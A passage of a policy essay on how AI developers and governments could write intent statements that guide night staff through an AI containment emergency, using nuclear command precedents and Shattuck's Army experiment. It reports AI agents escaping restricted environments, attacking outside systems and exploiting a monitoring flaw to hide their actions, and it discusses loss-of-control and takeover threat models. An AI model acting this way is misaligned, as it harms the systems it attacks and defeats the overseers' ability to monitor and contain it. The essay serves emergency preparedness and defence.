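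When an intent statement describes both the minimum conditions and the desired end state, staff can choose between partial successes. They discard any option that fails a minimum condition and take whichever of the rest comes closest to the desired state. For example, if containing an AI agent is a minimum condition and reopening a narrow network connection might let it out, staff keep the connection closed until morning. If no option meets every minimum condition, staff keep working toward the minimum and use the ranked priorities to decide which condition to go without for now.

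Leaders will find the minimum acceptable state harder to write than the desired one, because they have to name a loss they would tolerate. The company's lawyers may object to a sentence like "we accept that part of a model may leave the network". But staff who have only the desired state will keep pursuing it. An engineer who has read that no customer should lose service may well reopen the link at three.

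A return to normal business is a different end state, in which the agent is back at work, training has resumed and every customer is connected. Staff who are out of contact shouldn't aim for this, because it depends on restarts that the leaders have reserved for themselves and often on facts that take weeks to establish. Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction for much larger incidents. A runaway system may still exist after containment as long as it can't operate freely, but responders must remove the threat before recovery begins.

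For night staff, the minimum acceptable end state is a stable situation in which they can safely wait. A block that works only while an engineer retypes a command every ten minutes doesn't qualify. Leaders could require the conditions to hold for, say, twelve hours without anyone intervening.

### Conditions somebody can check

"The situation is under control" is too vague to be a useful end state, because two people looking at the same data can disagree about whether it is true. Five more specific conditions would suit most AI emergencies.

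| Condition | Who could verify it | What to do if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| The system has stopped, or staff know where every running instance is | Infrastructure staff, using power and network readings that the system cannot alter | Treat it as running and cut off more around it |
| Staff have located the copies | Security staff, and cloud providers from their own records | Assume that a copy exists, warn the providers and keep searching |
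| Essential services work | The hospitals and utilities themselves | Assume that they are down and start the fallbacks |
| The authorities know | The official who took the call | Try another route and log each attempt |
| Someone with authority has resumed command | Two members of staff, over a channel they trust | Hold the least acceptable state and restart nothing |

For the first condition, staff need evidence from outside the system. Sending a stop command proves little, as OpenAI found in September when its kill switch failed. A lack of monitoring alerts doesn't prove much either. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

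Locating copies is the hardest condition to verify, because nobody can prove that a copy doesn't exist. The emergency would never end if leaders demanded that proof, but accepting "we found none" would let them end it early after a careless search. It is better to define the condition by the search itself, with staff listing the places they have checked, the providers who have confirmed, and the places they could not check.

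"The authorities know" also needs a modest definition. According to Reuters, OpenAI began a review after the July incident and by late October had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Night staff can't find every victim, but they can make sure a named official has acknowledged a first warning.

To meet the last condition, staff should call the chief executive back on a number they already have, because an intruder could imitate the chief executive's voice. The chief executive should then hear or read the log before giving any orders. A chief executive who answers the phone half asleep and says to turn everything back on without knowing what happened has not resumed command in any useful sense.

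Outsiders could verify some of this later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire independently evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring on site. These groups could check whether a company has met its conditions for a restart, though they would be no help to the engineer responding to a crisis at night.

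### OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. Over the next three months, OpenAI repeatedly had to decide what to stop and when to start it again. Its announcements are the best public record of a developer making such decisions.

The first came immediately, when OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI explained this on 18 August, weeks after the restrictions began, so outsiders had no condition to check them against at the time.

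The second decision concerned Astra. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing and restricted network access. The condition for resuming was fairly clear, since each activity could restart once it met the requirements.

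OpenAI had set only part of that condition beforehand. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" while a Critical model is in development. OpenAI left the definition of "sufficiently" for later, and it was still defining the stricter requirements in the weeks after the July incident.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety and alignment work was due to move first. Its largest planned training run was also on hold while the company gathered "more evidence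 of alignment before proceeding", though it didn't say how much more. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

Then, on 20 September, a research model got onto the internet from a restricted environment. Five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models. The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026) reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. The company would never restart the affected training run, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. Condon reports that all other training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

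Three days into that pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On the same day, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, an "aspirational north star". Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

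OpenAI had decided in advance that a Critical rating would require safeguards during development, but it mostly worked out the conditions for resuming while the work was stopped, when it was losing money and research time every day. "Confident" is a particularly weak condition because it describes the state of mind of people who want to resume. The break-out exercise was much better, and OpenAI could have set a condition beforehand that training would not resume until a team of agents had tried and failed to escape for a fixed number of days.

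OpenAI's vagueness has some merit, because in 2025 nobody could have listed the right repairs for a failure that hadn't happened yet. Strict conditions for restarting may also make a company hesitate to stop, because it can't tell how long the pause will last. An intent statement shouldn't make the engineer's first pause harder. Leaders could avoid this by specifying only what kind of evidence they will require and who outside the company will see it, and leaving the repairs to be worked out after a failure occurs.

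Outside evidence was thin in October. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters. (They had found those flaws in a separate review earlier in the year, so their findings don't show that the repairs made during the pause were inadequate.)

### Different degrees of loss of control

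OpenAI could at least expect to train models again, but in a worse emergency that might not be possible, or even desirable. The Apollo Research report *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. From these the report derives three degrees of loss of control, each of which needs a different end state.

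| Degree | What it covers | An end state that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Staff have stopped the system and accounted for every copy, and normal work can resume after a review |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | The system cannot spread or act freely, though copies may survive, and essential services run on fallbacks |
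| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction | None |

If a company wrote only the first of these end states, staff in a bounded case would exhaust themselves searching for the last copy while the power was off. If it wrote only the second, they could abandon a small incident they might have fully resolved. Strict loss of control has no end state because nobody would be left to reach it, so a statement can help only by getting staff to act earlier.

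Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the degrees are not exact, and staff will rarely know on the first night which degree they face. An earlier clue is whether the system stays stopped when they stop it. If it does, they can aim for the first end state. If it starts again or turns up on another machine, they should settle for the second and call for help.

The end state should probably not use the phrase "loss of control", because its definitions differ. Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which applies only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the EU's code of practice, as Stix and colleagues read it, doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A company and a ministry using different definitions could disagree about whether an emergency had begun, and therefore about whether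 it had ended.

Stix and colleagues also doubt that the underlying danger will ever be over. They expect that AI systems will eventually have enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. Even if researchers solved alignment, an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger, so preparedness would mean holding the danger in "perennial suspension". This argument is theoretical, and they attach no probabilities to it. But if they are right, staff could never carry out a statement that told them to work until the danger had passed, so leaders can ask them only to contain the current incident.

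### Who could accept catastrophic losses in advance

Gruetzemacher's last resort against a hostile AI system is to shut down power and production, with "catastrophic collateral damage accepted to prevent existential outcome". The reasoning is that a country can recover from a month without electricity, whereas extinction is permanent. The phrase leaves open who would decide to accept the damage.

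A company's board can accept losses that fall on the company, such as a night's revenue, a ruined training run or the destruction of its best model. It has no standing to accept the deaths of strangers, who never agreed to the risk and can't vote the board out. A head of government has a better claim to make that decision, and has reason to make it beforehand because the event might move faster than a cabinet can meet. Gruetzemacher also suggests that credible containment measures and resilient infrastructure could deter an AI system that was considering a takeover, although this assumes the system would reason that way.

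Advance acceptance is dangerous, however. Suppose a shutdown would kill ten million people and, if the threat were real, have an even chance of saving all eight billion. A government that sought only to minimize expected deaths would order it whenever the probability of a real threat exceeded 0.25%. At that probability, 399 of every 400 shutdowns would kill ten million people when there was no threat. Gruetzemacher's demand for very strong evidence is much stricter, and it is justified because anyone who knew that a government would act on weak evidence could fake some.

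In 2005, Germany tried to accept a far smaller trade of this kind in advance, with a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if somebody meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power in 2006 because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save other people. The court did not decide whether the answer might differ for an attack aimed at destroying the state itself, the situation closest to Gruetzemacher's case. Shutting down a power grid is also different from shooting down an airliner, since nobody would be aiming at the people who died. Still, the ruling suggests that some governments could not lawfully make this promise.

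A legislature could create the power to order such a shutdown and define the evidence it requires, but leave the decision to the head of government when the crisis comes. An intent statement for anyone more junior should exclude such a shutdown from the losses they may accept. In the meantime, a ministry can reduce the harm a shutdown would do. Gruetzemacher recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, partly because leaders who expect the harm to be manageable are more likely to order a shutdown when they need one.

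### What a government has to add

A company reaches its end state once it has contained its systems, preserved the records and warned the people affected, but for a ministry the emergency may only be starting. If people hear that hospitals have lost a service and nobody can say why, they may empty pharmacies and cash machines. A ministry's end state therefore needs to include conditions for public order, such as that emergency calls and payments work and that officials have told people what to do.

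The least acceptable end state also needs to cover attribution, meaning who or what caused the event. A thief, a foreign government and a malfunctioning model can leave similar traces. In September, the evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported the story. If the same agents had tried to hack into a Chinese ministry's website, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected American spies. A duty officer can't settle attribution overnight, so the end state could instead require that the evidence is safe and that no official has publicly accused another state because of where a server is.

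Avoiding escalation can conflict with locating every copy. Gruetzemacher notes that containing a system that has spread abroad will take either coordination between states or violations of another country's sovereignty. The ministry has to decide beforehand which condition to relax. It could accept a surviving copy that the other government knows about and is watching, and forbid any operation on foreign machines without the minister's approval. This works only if the two governments can reach each other. Chatham House's 2026 report on preparing for an AI crisis recommends emergency channels for this purpose. Condon reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but duty officers would still need a number to call.

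Chatham House would also subject emergency powers to judicial limits and transparency. This suggests that a government's end state, unlike a company's, should require it to have given up any special powers it took, or to have a date for doing so. Gruetzemacher likewise wants to judge recovery by whether government has continued and humanity has kept its options open, as well as by how quickly services return.

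Chatham House's model of a fixed core with interchangeable parts also suits the definition of an acceptable end state. The core would contain the minimum conditions, and the interchangeable parts would cover different degrees of loss of control or the involvement of another state.

On the second day, the company may want to wipe the affected machines and reopen, while the ministry still needs them untouched so that investigators can establish who was responsible. The company's statement should therefore say that reaching its own end state doesn't permit staff to wipe or restart anything the government has asked the company to preserve.

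## Who writes and signs the statement

The US Army expects commanders to prepare their intent personally, even though their staffs write most of their orders. When possible, commanders also deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask what a phrase means. The Army's manual quotes William Slim, the British field marshal whose army drove the Japanese out of Burma in 1945. Slim supposed that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name during the war, but he had never written one, because he always had somebody who could do it better. He drafted only the intention, which his staff could not decide for him. It was usually the shortest paragraph, and Slim called it "the one overriding expression of will" that had to dominate the rest of the order and everything the soldiers did.

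An AI developer has policy staff and lawyers, and they would probably write a tidier intent statement than the chief executive would. But they can't decide whether a night of service is worth less than the model's weights. If the chief executive hasn't decided either, the drafters will have to guess, or more likely they will write a sentence so vague that nobody objects to it. A chief executive who has to write the paragraph personally will at least notice that the question is still open. (This isn't Slim's reason, but for a company it may be the better one.)

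Leaders can also write badly, and a chief executive may not know that hospitals depend on the network link. Under Slim's division of labour, staff can supply the facts and point out the consequences of a draft, but the leader still chooses the words.

### Authorship, authority and support

A leader who signs an intent statement might mean "I wrote this", "I permit you to do this" or "I will stand by you afterwards". The engineer on call needs all three assurances, and one person can't always give them.

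If the chief executive has written that the company would rather lose a night of service than its model weights, the engineer knows what the chief executive wants. But if the access rules let only the head of infrastructure cut the network link, an engineer who cuts it has still broken a rule. And if a patient dies during the outage and the family sues, the engineer doesn't know who will pay for a lawyer.

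In the Army, subordinates typically get their authority from orders and standing procedures, and training shows them whether the commander will support them. Even then, commanders are only supposed to underwrite good-faith mistakes in training, before the unit goes into combat, and otherwise to back "sound decisions". That would not reassure the engineer much, because someone else will decide the next day which decisions were sound.

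A developer's statement needs two sentences that a military commander can leave out. One names the roles that may act, for example "anyone on the on-call roster may cut any outgoing network link". In the other, the company promises not to discipline people who act in good faith within the limits, even if the alarm turns out to be false, and to pay for their legal defence, though it can't promise that they won't be prosecuted.

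### Who could sign for a company

The natural author is the chief executive, whose voice staff already know and whose decisions they follow every day. But the chief executive may not have final authority.

At OpenAI, under the terms that the Delaware Department of Justice secured in 2025, the nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards that the business doesn't want. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but may not join the corporation's, although the chair can observe its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. (Those directors must themselves consider only the mission on safety questions, so the committee is a second check.)

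Engineers at OpenAI take orders from managers who report to Sam Altman, and may never have spoken to anyone on the committee. But if the committee halts a model's release, Altman cannot override it. The committee's power over training runs is less clear. It oversees development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure in the Delaware terms is halting a release.

Formal authority can also fail when staff do not accept it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A statement signed only by a committee would have legal weight but might not persuade the staff on duty at night. Altman's signature alone would persuade them, but the committee could overrule part of the statement.

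Anthropic divides final authority differently, as Fortune described in October 2026, when the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their own company. Amodei directs the staff day to day, but the board, most of which the trustees choose, can normally dismiss a chief executive.

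Neither the trustees nor the founders' holding company would give the engineer orders in an emergency, but both can influence who is in charge afterwards, when the company has to keep its promise of support. Their own power could also change. The founders lose control once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

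| Signer | What the signature adds | What the signer cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The wishes of the person staff already follow | Bind the board or a successor |
| Board | A grant of authority and a promise of support that outlast the chief executive | Answer questions at night |
| Safety committee | Assurance that commercial pressure will not reverse a safety halt | Direct staff in their daily work |
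| Controlling shareholders | A signal that they will not replace leaders for honouring the text | Give operational orders |

It is probably best for the chief executive to write the statement and the board to adopt it by resolution. A committee like OpenAI's should also endorse the parts about halting and restarting. Controlling shareholders don't need to sign, although a public letter from Anthropic's trustees would make the promise of support more believable. Each extra signer may want to soften a sentence, so a board that dislikes the draft should send it back to its author rather than rewrite it. The company will also need a new signature whenever the author leaves.

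### Who could sign for a government

The head of an agency knows the duty officers and their equipment, but can grant only the powers that the agency already has. A minister usually has wider legal powers and answers to parliament for their use. But an AI emergency might involve the ministries for energy, health, defence and policing on the same night. A head of government can tell them all which aim comes first, which no minister can do.

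However, a head of government knows little about any one control room and can't create legal powers by signing a letter. The Army deals with a similar problem by requiring each commander to write an intent that fits within the intent of the commander two levels up. A prime minister could likewise write a few sentences ranking the government's aims, and each minister could add what the ministry's staff may do to serve them. The agency head would then go through the combined statement with the duty officers in person. If the minister's text conflicts with the prime minister's, the officer follows the prime minister's.

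In preparing for nuclear war, two governments have already written instructions for people who might have to make a grave decision after losing contact with their leaders.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, every British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Gower (2019), who was the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control, describes the system in *United Kingdom*.

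Only the prime minister can order a launch. In a crisis, the prime minister may nominate deputies to make the decision if the prime minister dies. The letters are for an attack that has killed the prime minister and every deputy, or has destroyed so much of the communications network that no order can get through. A commander who suspects such an attack must complete an exhaustive series of checks before opening the safe.

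The submarines' missiles have no locks that need a code from London, so the crew are able to fire them and lack only permission. The engineer is in much the same position, since one command would cut the link.

The government has never published a prime minister's letter to submarine commanders. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* quotes a 2016 Guardian report of the supposed options: retaliate, sail to Australia, join the Americans if they still have a command to join, or use one's own judgement. Forces News also counts four. If these reports are right, the letters are less like intent statements than they appear. "Retaliate" is an order. "Use your own judgement" gives the commander authority without any intent to guide its use. It would also let the commander decide whether to fire, which is hard to square with a defence minister's statement to MPs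 in February 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Deterrent* (2026), that only the prime minister can authorise firing.

A short list of options may be enough when the only real question is whether to fire. An AI emergency involves far too many choices to list, so staff need reasons they can use to work out what to do.

The strongest evidence for personal authorship comes from two politicians who would have given opposite orders. The American Prospect's *human button* (2008) describes interviews from the BBC radio programme for which the government first disclosed some of these procedures. James Callaghan, a former prime minister, indicated that he would have retaliated even if Britain had already been destroyed. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, would not have. The two men belonged to the same party and sat in the same cabinets. A commander who inferred the government's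 wishes from its published policy would have been wrong about one of them. Healey also had to hide his view during exercises to keep his job, so the exercises did not show officials what he would really have done.

The system has three weaknesses that a developer shouldn't copy. The first is that commanders can't read the letter until nobody is left to explain it. The Army delivers intent in person to prevent this.

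Also, almost nobody can learn from the old letters. The Ministry of Defence told tompashby in July 2026 that it had no documents showing what the options were, and that it doesn't keep letters once a new prime minister has replaced them. If a past prime minister wrote something ambiguous, their successors won't find out.

One submarine is always at sea, so after a change of prime minister its commander presumably holds the former prime minister's letter until a replacement arrives. In 2015 a member of parliament asked David Cameron when he had replaced the guidance that his predecessor, Gordon Brown, had given to the submarine on patrol in 2010. According to Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2015), Cameron confirmed that incoming prime ministers write such letters but declined to comment further.

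The slow procedure for opening the letter makes sense for submarines, because they are hard to find and can retaliate next week as well as today. If the engineer had to follow the same procedure, the whole file would be transferred out of the building before the checks were finished.

### Eisenhower's advance authority

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time, a practice called pre-delegation. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower asked for a policy in March 1956 and later that year authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers. He approved general guidelines in May 1957 and instructions for the senior commanders in late 1959.

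Much of the delay was over wording. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows Eisenhower tightening successive drafts so that nobody could assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". He thought that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He also sent Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the letter and spirit of the text. Staff wrote the drafts, but Eisenhower shaped the wording himself.

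The instructions began with their purpose, which was to defend the United States, its territories and its forces when there was no time for a presidential decision. The attack determined what a commander could do. The National Security Archive reconstructs the main cases from a 1964 summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Lyndon Johnson.

| Situation | What a commander could do without the president |
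|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threatened the United States from the upper atmosphere or the high seas | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting anyone |
| Soviet forces attacked American forces abroad | Try to consult, then use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States | Try to consult, then, for the head of Strategic Air Command, order an attack on Soviet territory |

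The more people an action might kill, the harder a commander had to try to reach the president first. A developer could grade its permissions in the same way. Staff could suspend an account without calling anybody, but would have to try to reach the chief executive before shutting down a data centre. The rule about how hard to try is also worth borrowing. A commander had to make every effort to consult the president "consistent with the preservation of his command", which for the engineer would mean calling for as long as the file transfer left time to act.

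Eisenhower imposed other limits that would work in an intent statement:

- The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or a successor.
- Commanders could not pass it down to their own subordinates without the president's specific approval.
- In the text for Strategic Air Command, which the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces with cuts, one provision applied only if an authenticated nuclear attack had occurred and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were also out of reach.
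- A 1957 draft, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, restricted commanders to the weapons and military targets that were necessary, and required them to report to the president immediately.

The ban on delegating authority suits nuclear weapons, but at an AI company it could leave the night shift without the authority to act. A developer therefore has to grant that authority directly to the most junior role that might need it.

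#### What went wrong

Nobody ever used the authority, so the problems officials identified were hypothetical. In January 1961 Bundy warned President John Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war in response to a large Russian military action. Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis.

In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he concluded that only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack. Fourteen months later, he nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as the original.

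Johnson's officials also seem to have been mistaken about who was next in line. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reproduces a military aide's notes of a briefing on 4 March 1964. If commanders could not reach the president, they were to turn to the vice president, and if there was no vice president, the power was "in McNamara's hands". The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line. If the people at that briefing could get the order wrong, a duty officer could too, so an intent statement should list the roles in sequence.

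The most serious flaw emerged in October 1968. According to Burr, the standing orders then called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the orders. "This was dangerous," Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, told the president. The revised orders allowed a limited response against the country responsible, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

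Eisenhower worked hard to prevent a mistaken war and insisted that a commander must know that a nuclear attack on the United States had in fact occurred. A war plan required a nuclear response to a conventional attack, though Burr can't establish which plan. But a president can carefully revise a statement of intent while the war plan commits commanders to something else. A chief executive who writes that hospitals come first should likewise check whether the company's shutdown script disconnects them.

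### Could companies and governments sign one text?

A single statement for both developer and government is attractive because a serious emergency at a developer soon becomes the government's emergency too. The engineer and the duty officer would work from the same ranking of aims and mean the same thing by "contained".

Signers can grant authority only to their own people. A minister can't promise an engineer that the company won't fire anyone, and a chief executive can't permit an official to disconnect a power station. The government and the company may also be opponents within a week of the crisis, as OpenAI and California's attorney general have been since the Hugging Face incident. An engineer might reasonably hesitate to write an honest log if the investigators had helped write the instructions.

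AI companies and governments signed texts together in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that, to carry out the accord, six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

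More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have also signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask for a pause.

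| Text | Who signed | What they promised or asked for | What it gives staff on the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | President Trump and AI companies; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are carrying out the new steps | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later | Perhaps a safety team to call |
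| Paris Call | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta | Outside testing and shared alerts | A reason to warn others, but no deadline |
| Pacing the Frontier | More than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki | Government support for tools to slow AI development | Nothing they can act on |

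None of these texts was written for staff on duty at night. The accord's commitments concern how companies organise and check themselves, although the standards due in January could require each company to name who may halt a system when its leaders are asleep. The Paris Call comes closest to an instruction. An engineer who knew of it might feel obliged to alert other companies, but would still need to know whom to call and whether the company's lawyers had to agree first.

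"Pacing the Frontier" is a petition in which employees tell a government what they want, whereas an intent statement goes from leaders to their staff. Several signers, including Amodei at Anthropic, could write an intent statement for their own staff tomorrow. Amodei's signature on the petition doesn't authorise anyone at Anthropic to stop anything.

The employees' statement also shows that people can sign the same words and mean different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than panic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Such differences are normal for a petition, which needs only enough agreement to make a request. But a night engineer trying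 to work out from the statement whether to halt a training run would get different answers from different signers.

Two statements with a few identical sentences would work better than one joint text. In the identical sentences, the company and the ministry could agree on who calls whom, what "contained" means and which evidence neither may destroy. Each would then rank its own aims and make promises to its own staff.

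### Publishing the statement or keeping it secret

Britain keeps its letters secret because secrecy helps them deter an attack. Gower explains that an enemy planning to destroy the whole government can't rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation, whatever the letter contains. A prime minister who privately agreed with Healey could still deter an attack, but only while nobody else knew.

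A developer gains much less from uncertainty about how it will respond. A firm policy deters better when the company announces it, because a thief has more reason to stay away after learning that night staff will cut the connection if they suspect a theft.

Secrecy also depends on having very few readers. Eisenhower expected six or seven commanders to read his instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. The public didn't learn that the instructions existed until the early 1980s. A large developer might have hundreds of people on its on-call rosters, some of whom will leave for competitors. Its leaders should assume that the text will leak.

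The American case also suggests that secrecy can keep mistakes from being corrected. Burr notes that even people writing top secret studies of command and communications were constrained from discussing the advance authority, although it was central to their subject. The order to strike China regardless of who had attacked remained in place until 1968. Secrecy may not have been the cause, and Burr can't explain why Johnson's advisers acted only then. But an outsider reading the plan might well have asked why the United States would strike China if China had not attacked.

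Secret instructions can also tempt leaders into public denials. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater spoke about commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and President Johnson denied that they had any. Bundy advised a correction in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception, but Johnson never made one. The commanders still had written permission to do what the president had told the country they could not do. An engineer whose leaders publicly denied such written permission would have good reason to doubt their promise of support.

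The best objection to publishing the statement is that it changes what leaders are willing to write. Admitting that part of a model may leave the network would be embarrassing in a newspaper and perhaps expensive in court, so leaders who expect customers and regulators to read the statement may give general assurances about security instead. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had a similar fear about the nuclear instructions. He expected them to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of American weapons or try to expel American forces.

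That objection is serious, but keeping the statement secret doesn't really resolve it. If the statement leaks, or a court orders the company to hand it over, outsiders will read the embarrassing sentence anyway and ask why the company hid it. Hospitals have a particular claim to know beforehand that the developer might cut them off to protect a model.

Leaders should write the statement for their staff and then publish the same text, including the losses they would accept and the promise to support those who act. They should withhold only the phone numbers, technical thresholds and shutdown procedures. If the lawyers insist on a gentler public version, the company should publish nothing and give staff the blunt one, because an engineer who has seen two versions will wonder which the leaders will stand by.

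## Testing whether staff understand the statement, and keeping it current

A chief executive can write an intent statement, have the board adopt it and publish it, and still not know what the engineer on call will do with it. The chief executive can find out before an emergency by giving the engineer a situation nobody planned for and comparing the engineer's answer with their own. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point, tried this with four US Army battalions, and the answers matched poorly.

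### Shattuck's experiment

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

An investigator read the orders and wrote two surprise reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. According to Shattuck, the intent statement contained enough information to guide a response in both cases. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, then compared this with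 what the company commanders said they would do.

Sixteen company commanders responding to two reports each gave 32 responses.

| Result | Responses |
|---|---|
| The response matched, and the company commander had understood the intent | 11 |
| The response matched by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the information | 3 |
| The battalion commander accepted the response, but it differed substantially from the expected one | 3 |
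| The response did not match | 15 |

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches out of 32, or 53%. Shattuck also calculated a stricter figure of 11, or 34%, by leaving out the six doubtful matches.

Unlike the engineer, the company commanders were professional officers who had spent a week working from the order and had explained their plans to its author. Even so, about half or more of them did something their superior did not expect.

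#### What the successful readers did

The company commanders whose responses matched first worked out where their own and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the battalion's procedures and the intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

The commanders whose responses did not match generally did not mention the intent statement. Some would not act without more information, and others kept to their assigned mission even after a nearby event had put the battalion's larger aims at risk. One wanted to move his unit when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way. In a few cases the two commanders defined a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently. An AI company could easily have the same problem with "contain" or "isolate".

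This suggests that leaders should check whether staff use the statement at all before revising its wording. It doesn't prove that consulting the statement produced the better answers, since a more capable officer might both consult it and choose well.

Firth's survey, in which far fewer American than British officers put the commander's intent first, offers a possible reason for ignoring it. Stewart suggests that the two groups may have had different things in mind. American intent statements often repeat the plan, so an American officer can find much of the same material elsewhere in the order. If that is right, a developer that pads its intent statement with steps from the incident plan will teach its engineers to skip it. (Firth asked 60 officers for their opinions and did not test what any of them understood, so this is only a guess.)

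The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer under them did not do noticeably better. This casts some doubt on the Marine Corps University's advice that a commander can write less for subordinates who know the commander well, but sixteen people are too few to refute it.

#### How much the numbers can bear

The 95% confidence interval for the battalion commanders' figure would run from about 36% to 69% if the 32 responses were independent, but the eight from each battalion all depended on one statement, whose author also judged the responses. In effect, Shattuck tested only four intent statements, so one unusually bad writer could have changed the total substantially.

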